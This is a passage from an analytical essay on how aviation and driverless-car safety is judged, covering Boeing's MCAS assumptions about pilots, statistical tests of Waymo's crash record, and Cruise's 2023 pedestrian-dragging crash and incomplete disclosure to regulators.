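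The decision was less reckless than the figure of 15 crashes suggests, because nobody intended to leave MCAS unfixed for 30 years. The estimate is equivalent to about one crash per 10,000 aircraft per year. At that rate, the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would together have had about a 2% chance of a crash in seven months. A regulator might accept that risk for a short time, although the crash rate is still far above the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

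The weak point in the analysis was its assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. At the time, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts would have been only 2%. Two flights are very little evidence, and the directive might have improved the odds. But if half of all crews would fail, the expected number of crashes before July rises fiftyfold, to more than one. The House committee also considered the one-in-100 assumption far too optimistic, and called the decision to keep flying a gamble with public safety.

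Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft's left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about 12 seconds after the push began, three times as late as Boeing had assumed. After a second activation, the crew apparently switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the directive instructed. The stabiliser was still badly out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the motor off, they could move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash.

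The official investigations largely agreed on what went wrong. Indonesian investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and found in a simulator that two uncorrected MCAS activations made the column too heavy to move. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing had assumed. The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. JATR warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

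### What changed

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and let the pilots overpower it with the control column. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed a law that tightened certification and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

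The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes the agency as delegating less to manufacturers and examining more closely what they assume about pilots, including response times. The agency also uses independent advisory boards, one of which is reviewing the Boeing 777X. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires more companies to have a formal system for managing safety. JATR had suggested such systems as one way to make safety analysts independent of designers.

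Progress on the assumptions about pilots has been slower. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the agency aimed to issue new guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025, six years after JATR found no evidence for the old figure. In 2024, the industry group GAMA published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis*, a method for anticipating pilots' mistakes.

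The new law also delayed other versions of the aircraft. The FAA certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 (AFP, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, 2026) and the MAX 10 that October (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Starting one year after the MAX 10's certification, the FAA will not issue an airworthiness certificate for any new MAX without an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, according to PolicyRisk (2025). Both changes address the confusion that the two crews faced.

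In July 2026, the FAA also restored Boeing's power to certify that each finished 737 MAX and 787 is fit to fly. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and government inspectors had done these checks in alternate weeks since the previous September and had reached similar findings. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that Boeing can spot badly built aircraft, but it is little evidence of whether Boeing can spot a bad design, since MCAS was dangerous even on aircraft built as intended.

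### Can a safety rating count on a rescue?

One explanation for the failure is that Boeing misapplied a sound method. The regulations already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive. If Boeing had simulated the whole sensor fault, updated its analysis in 2016 and taken the ten-second result seriously, it would probably have rated the hazard catastrophic and used both sensors. The same certification process has also helped produce a very good safety record. JATR's chairman cited a rate of about one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years.

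But Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the work after the first crash and found no breach of the regulations. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. Careful engineers could have followed the rules and still had no sound basis for the rating.

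The rating also concealed how reliable the pilots had to be. Suppose MCAS activates falsely $f$ times per flight hour, and a fraction $r$ of crews fail to recover and crash. To keep such crashes within the catastrophic limit,

$$f \times r \leq 10^{-9}$$

If false activations occur at the limit for a major condition, $f = 10^{-5}$, then at most one crew in 10,000 may fail. Under the FAA's later assumption that one in 100 would fail, crashes would occur at 100 times the permitted rate. Nobody could realistically have tested for a failure rate as low as one in 10,000, because by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 30,000 simulator trials without a crash, using crews who did not know what was coming.

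This suggests that a severity rating is unreliable when it treats human rescue as certain, though it does not rule out counting on pilots. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by saying that "Pilots are part of the system". If so, engineers should assume that pilots sometimes fail, as other parts do. Suppose 30 ordinary crews faced the full set of alarms without warning and all recovered. The upper bound on their failure rate would be 10%, and MCAS would then be allowed to activate falsely at most once in 100 million hours. Relying on a single exposed sensor would have been very hard to justify at that rate. The House committee cites 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

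Tests like this cover only the faults that engineers think to simulate, so JATR recommends removing hazards through design first and relying on pilots as little as possible. This matters more as automation improves, because people monitor reliable machines less closely and get less practice at taking over. If an update halves the number of false activations but makes crews three times as likely to mishandle one, the number of resulting crashes will rise by 50%.

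## Waymo and how much driving is enough evidence

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to step in when the system fails, as Boeing expected its pilots to do, so its passengers and everyone near it depend on the machine. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Unlike a flight-control computer, they do a job that people also do on the same streets, so their crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Whether they have driven far enough to show that they are safer than people depends on which crashes one counts.

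### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher is

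$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Researchers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in the early 1990s. At the lower standard of 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

The figure of 275 million is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Suppose driverless cars really do kill people 20% less often than human drivers. If $\lambda_H$ is the human death rate and $\lambda_A$ is the driverless one, the distance needed to show the difference with 95% confidence is about

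$$n = \lambda_A \left(\frac{1.645}{\lambda_H - \lambda_A}\right)^2 \approx 5 \text{ billion miles}$$

About 43 people would die over that distance, and the test would still have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars. The required distance depends on the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

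Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not establish that the cars were safe. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. Waymo has since driven close to 275 million miles by running a taxi service, so the public took part in the test.

### Starting from a partial belief

As with aircraft software, an assessor who already has reason to think a car is safe might need less testing, but how much she needs depends heavily on her prior belief. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires her to specify only as much prior belief as she can defend.

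Before any road testing, she states how confident she is that the car meets an engineering goal. In the main example, she is 90% sure that it is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate of no more than $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per mile. Her confidence might come from simulations, or from checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. She also sets a lower limit of $10^{-15}$ on any car's fatality rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

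Many different beliefs fit these two statements. The 10% doubt could mean the car is slightly worse than a human driver, or a hundred times worse. Statisticians normally fill in the details with a convenient curve, which adds information the assessor never had. Zhao and colleagues instead search all the beliefs that fit and use the one that leaves her least confident after the test.

If nobody dies, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to expose. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Clean miles raise the odds exponentially, so the distance needed is

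$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.09 \times 10^{-8} - 1.09 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If she had been only 10% sure, she would need 476 million miles.

This advantage disappears when there are deaths. In another example, 43 people have died and the assessor wants to show that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. Other methods require 5 to 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion. The worst case now puts the 90% at the floor instead of the goal. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so each death divides the odds that the car is that good, rather than slightly worse than the target, by about nine million. Offsetting the effect of one death on those odds takes about 1.8 billion miles without a death.

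Zhao and colleagues defend the extra distance on public safety grounds. It prevents hidden optimism, but much of the distance comes from the floor, which is nearly arbitrary. With a floor of $10^{-12}$, the same formula gives 45 billion miles. Few assessors would put all their confidence in the car killing only once in a quadrillion miles. Zhao and colleagues accept that someone who can justify more detailed beliefs will get a less pessimistic answer.

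### What the crash data show

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Its latest figures run to June 2026 and cover surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the last two columns of the table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
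|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The figures for each city match the total of three serious crashes. At the benchmark rate of 0.39 per million miles, San Francisco would have had 32 serious crashes over 82.4 million miles, and a 93.9% reduction leaves two. At 0.10 per million, Phoenix would have had nine over 92.1 million miles, and an 89.5% reduction leaves one. The other three cities had none.

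A count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The result is convincing despite the small count because human drivers would have had many more serious crashes.

However, the count may be incomplete. Waymo requests the police report for each apparently serious crash and marks the case as unknown until the report arrives. In its data to December 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a 92% reduction, which also implies three crashes. The count therefore stayed the same over six months while Waymo added roughly 100 million miles. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver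 went to hospital with serious injuries. This crash may be missing from the count because police graded the injuries as less severe or because their report was late. Adding it would lower the reduction only to 93%, and doubling the count to six would lower it to 90%.

The cars have done best at avoiding the crashes that a careful driver can prevent. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. Front-to-rear collisions were only 48% below the benchmark, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

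### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has also compared Waymo with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's published mileage but judged for themselves which crashes to count.

This judgement matters because companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, while people do not report about half of their crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a naive comparison would make Waymo look 83% worse.

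The researchers read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 of the 372, including doubtful cases. That gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin.

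The Austin figure rests on two crashes in about 560,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers there. Waymo's cars have now driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 84% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's own benchmark, so the early result was probably noise.

The method relies on descriptions written by the operators, which is a weakness. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to reports from all driverless-car companies. On a sample like the one IIHS used, the model judged 26.8% of incidents to be at least possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Jang also found that the descriptions sometimes left out injuries and airbag deployments that the same reports recorded elsewhere. If IIHS undercounted Waymo's crashes by the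 same proportion, the true rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate.

The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars were struck from behind in two-vehicle crashes 40% less often than human-driven ones. This gives little support to another worry, that driverless cars cause collisions by braking unexpectedly. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often.

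### Choosing the human benchmark

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.27. Waymo adjusts the police figures upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas where everyone crashes more often. Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes.

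Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they raise the human crash rate considerably. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 with the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers. This counts Waymo's minor injuries, leaves out many of the human drivers' minor injuries and ignores where the cars drive. Waymo would still have 55% fewer injury crashes, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of the improvement more than whether there is one.

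Crashes also have to be counted the same way for the fleet and for human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's rate should be compared with the drivers' rate. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile instead would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

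Both studies exclude freeways, so neither shows how Waymo performs at high speed. The cities in the data get little or no snow. Neither study could match Waymo and human driving by time of day or speed limit, because nobody has human mileage broken down that way. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

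Injury figures are also harder to compare because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the more severe crashes that Jang examined, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers. Jang therefore attributes about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66% to empty cars.

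Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars avoid crashes, and don't just have fewer occupants to injure. Having nobody in a car that crashes also benefits the public, unless empty trips add a lot of traffic. With an injury-crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before it had as many injury crashes.

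The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Human drivers of newer cars are a tougher benchmark. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. These percentages are based on only two claims against Waymo, but they suggest that newer vehicles alone do not explain its advantage.

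### New software and new cities

The 271.3 million miles cover multiple versions of Waymo's software, which the company updates regularly. Waymo combines the results from all versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), which considers how to insure such fleets, treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk.

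A good safety record across all software versions could hide a bad update. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update made such crashes ten times as likely, we would expect about two in the next 20 million miles, with an 11% chance of none. Minor crashes would give an earlier warning if the update also made them more common.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much a car's driving record still counts after the car is changed. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the assessor who began 90% sure. If she is certain that a new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because she is less confident about how the new version compares with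 the old one than she initially was about the original car.

The same calculation applies to a new city. A system trained mostly in Phoenix might perform less well at the crowded intersections of San Francisco. In Jang's insurance model, each city's own record gets a weight of 12% to 46% in estimating its crash rate, and the rest comes from experience elsewhere. Relying on data from elsewhere is reasonable for Atlanta, where Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles, but would be less reliable for a city with icy winters.

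Waymo's record is no evidence about other companies, either. American law requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says that current data collection "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The researchers had to read hundreds of reports by hand, which will become impractical as fleets grow.

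### What can be said about deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn and let a pedestrian cross. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

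The Dallas crash is excluded because it happened after Waymo's June cut-off and in a city its data do not cover. That leaves two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence favours Waymo but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers earlier years and a different mix of streets. Waymo has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate rate for them.

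Other people appear to have started both the Tempe and Dallas crashes, but excluding such crashes for Waymo alone would be unfair, since the human figure also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol-related crashes at 41% of fatal crashes. Leaving those out of the human figure would lower the expected number from six to about 3.5, and a count of two would then be unremarkable. Waymo's record is therefore not yet enough to tell whether it has fewer fatal crashes than sober drivers.

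Waymo has also nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. With two fatal crashes, the same standard requires about 578 million miles, and with three, 711 million. The conservative method with a 90% prior belief would require about 3 billion miles after two fatal crashes. That belief is no longer tenable if it covers crashes caused by other people. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes a hundred times less often than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the chance of two or more so far would be less than one in 2,000.

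The 95% reduction in serious crashes can't simply be applied to deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so its three serious crashes probably include the two fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. For human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. The difference could be chance, or careful driving may prevent most serious crashes but protect people less from the most reckless drivers.

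Simulations offer some indirect evidence. When Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. This suggests that the software could prevent many deaths, but the simulations do not test for new kinds of crashes that only a machine would cause. The road data should soon be more informative. At the human rate, Waymo would have about nine fatal crashes in 400 million miles, and a total of three or fewer would meet the 5% threshold. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach that distance in early 2027.

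### Deciding that a car is safe enough

Waymo has to decide whether each version of its software is "safe enough" before releasing it, when that version has no record on public roads. It therefore does not treat its crash record as proof that its cars are safe enough. It checks each version against internal approval guidelines, which it calls its Safety Framework, and makes a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated operating conditions.

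Waymo's safety case describes the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. Its central claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". To support this claim, the company breaks down the hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses whether the evidence meets them. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service.

For example, the hazard might be a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The criterion could be that the car avoids at least as many of these collisions as a sober driver who is watching the right part of the road. Waymo uses a model driver of this kind in its collision-avoidance tests, and this is a stricter standard than the average driver in its crash data. The evidence could be thousands of simulated encounters and reasons to believe that the simulated children move like real ones. A mistake about how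 children move could undermine the whole argument, as Boeing's assumption about pilots did.

The crash record is a later check on this process. If versions that passed the review crashed more often than expected, the tests or the criteria must have been wrong. The low crash rate so far is good evidence that the process has not approved a badly unsafe version for general use. It is weaker evidence that the process would catch a rare and deadly fault, because such a fault could stay hidden for tens of millions of miles.

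Whether a risk is "unreasonable" is also a matter of judgement rather than measurement. Waymo (2026) points readers to a paper that sets out the company's acceptance criteria, so outsiders can at least dispute them. But a safety case is a developer's own argument for its product, and the people who share the road with the cars have not agreed to the criteria. The public had little else to rely on when Waymo first removed its human drivers.

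Waymo now drives enough to discover some mistakes quickly. In early 2026, its fleet drove about 5 million miles every nine days, with three or four injury crashes on average. If an update went to every car and raised the injury-crash rate to twice the human benchmark, there would be about 38 injury crashes in nine days. The company would know within days that something was wrong, though dozens of people might already have been hurt. An update that doubled only the rate of fatal crashes could go unnoticed for a year.

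## Cruise and why a lower average risk may not be enough

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in October 2023. Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise reported the crash but did not explicitly tell its main regulators about the dragging. The case exposes two problems with judging a machine by its average crash rate, since a good rate can hide a dangerous fault and is often based on the company's own figures.

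### The crash

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A Nissan with a human driver and a Cruise car with nobody inside were approaching the crosswalk side by side. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

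In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together what the Cruise car did from investigations the company commissioned. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software was tracking the Nissan but did not account for the possibility that it might hit her. When she landed in the car's lane, she was 21.5 feet ahead, and braking at once would have kept the car from hitting her. The car issued its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

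The car stopped within two seconds of hitting the woman, then set off again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and begun pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to leave the car in a safe position. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if her legs had not made a wheel slip. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had set off without their input.

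Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found no hardware or software failure, which points to a weakness in the design. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise (2024) published a report on its disclosures, written by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired. On the night of the crash, executives focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer wrote on the company's chat system that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day.

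In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video and said nothing about the dragging, expecting officials to ask about anything they noticed. Officials at two key regulators, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), probably couldn't see the video properly because of connection problems. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw it clearly that afternoon, spotted the second movement and asked about it. NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it had to file after one day and after ten days.

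The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because the car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet could not respond safely to such incidents, and because Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

The fines were modest. California's utilities commission, the CPUC, questioned Cruise's initial offer of $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 added $1.5 million. According to SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site, Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times as much as all its fines combined. In December 2024, GM (2024) stopped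 funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing the time and resources the work would need.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the agreement, Cruise would pay a $500,000 fine and avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms for three years. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, although companies sometimes admit wrongdoing to avoid a trial.

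### Why candour affects the other evidence

The bad driving and the incomplete reporting were separate failures. Cruise developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the impact, but no update could restore confidence in what the company had told regulators. Koopman argues that poor disclosure, rather than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. But the DMV's first ground might have been enough on its own, since other Cruise cars could have repeated the manoeuvre.

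Cruise's chief executive had refused to pause the fleet, calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall record. Cruise said the crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles. By Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. If this was Cruise's only serious crash, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from almost zero to nearly three times the human rate. Cruise's record was too short to show whether its cars were safer than human drivers.

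More driving reduces that uncertainty, but it does not remove doubts about whether a company reports its crashes honestly. Suppose a company reports 10 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. Its cars have halved the rate if those were all the crashes, but if it left out another 10, its cars are no safer than human drivers. If it kept leaving out half its crashes over ten times the distance, the data would look like even stronger evidence of an improvement that does not exist.

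Cruise did not conceal the crash itself, and no omission as serious came to light in its earlier reports. It reviewed them and added details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Even so, a regulator that has discovered one important omission has good reason to check evidence it would otherwise have accepted, such as simulation results that outsiders cannot reproduce. The company's integrity, which Mayer and colleagues treat as part of trustworthiness, matters most for this kind of evidence. Insurance claims and police reports remain useful because people outside the company file them.

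Withholding information about a fault can also increase the risk directly, because regulators cannot press for the repair of a fault they do not know about. Cruise's cars kept driving for three weeks with the fault that had caused the dragging.

### Positive risk balance and its critics

*Positive risk balance* is the criterion that a machine should cause no more harm overall than the human activity it replaces. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) trace it to a German ethics commission, which said in 2017 that licensing automated driving could not be justified unless it promised less harm than human driving. The criterion is like the reliance rule, but gives no credit for the time or money the machine saves. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe positive risk balance as the main criterion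 that both Waymo and Cruise used in public.

Even after the crash, Cruise may have met a standard of lower average risk than human drivers, since its record was compatible with a lower rate of serious crashes. But meeting that standard would have been a poor reason not to fix 950 cars that could drive off with a person underneath.

Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They want a like-for-like comparison, so that the benefit of other equipment is not attributed to the software. Suppose cars with automatic emergency braking crash 30% less often than the average car, and switching on the self-driving software raises their crash rate by 11%, the increase one analysis found among early users of an automation feature. The cars would still crash 22% less often than average, even though the software had made them less safe.

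Their next condition is that the machine should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. For example, driverless cars might replace all the human drivers in a city where those drivers had killed 100 people a year.

| People killed each year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 70 | 25 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

If autonomous cars cut total deaths by 30% but raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by 50%, they would meet the positive risk balance criterion. Someone who both rides in cars and walks might be safer on balance, but someone who never gets into a car would be in more danger and gain nothing in return. Koopman and Widen would expect the public to reject these cars.

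If the city keeps the cars off the roads for a year while engineers improve pedestrian detection, 15 fewer pedestrians and cyclists die but 45 more occupants do. The delay is hard to defend if the improvement is years away. The city might do better to allow the cars only on roads with few pedestrians. The condition also becomes unworkable if regulators divide road users into too many groups. Even if the cars had no effect on any group, testing 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

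Koopman and Widen also want negligent driving to be extremely rare. A person who has saved 1,000 lives is still guilty if she kills someone by running a red light, and they would hold a computer driver to the same standard. The Cruise car's acceleration towards a woman in a crosswalk may have broken California's rules of the road. Koopman and Widen would also count crashes caused by other drivers, so Cruise could not have dismissed this one by blaming the Nissan's driver.

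Their conditions also include conformity to industry safety standards. American law does not require carmakers to follow standards such as ISO 26262. Following them is evidence that a car will be safe rather than a separate kind of safety, so it matters most before a fleet has driven far enough to have a useful crash record.

No particular behaviour should pose an unreasonable risk, whatever the vehicle's average risk. NHTSA already takes this approach to recalls. Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically based recall decisions on a vehicle's overall risk balance.

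Their last condition is fairness, including who bears the risks of testing and who takes the blame. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with its work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

Much of this argument concerns what the public will accept, but people can be outraged by a change that saves lives. The conditions on negligence and particular behaviours are better justified, because engineers can often repair a recurring fault without giving up the machine's other benefits. A low average risk is therefore no reason to leave the fault in place.

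### School buses

Waymo has a much lower rate of serious crashes than its human benchmark, but its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Drivers must stop for these signals because children may be crossing. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

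Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). The fault could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

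In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The review does not mean that the repair failed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, but a car gets a citation only if someone catches the violation. NHTSA's order against Cruise required the company to report observed violations as well as citations, which is a better measure.

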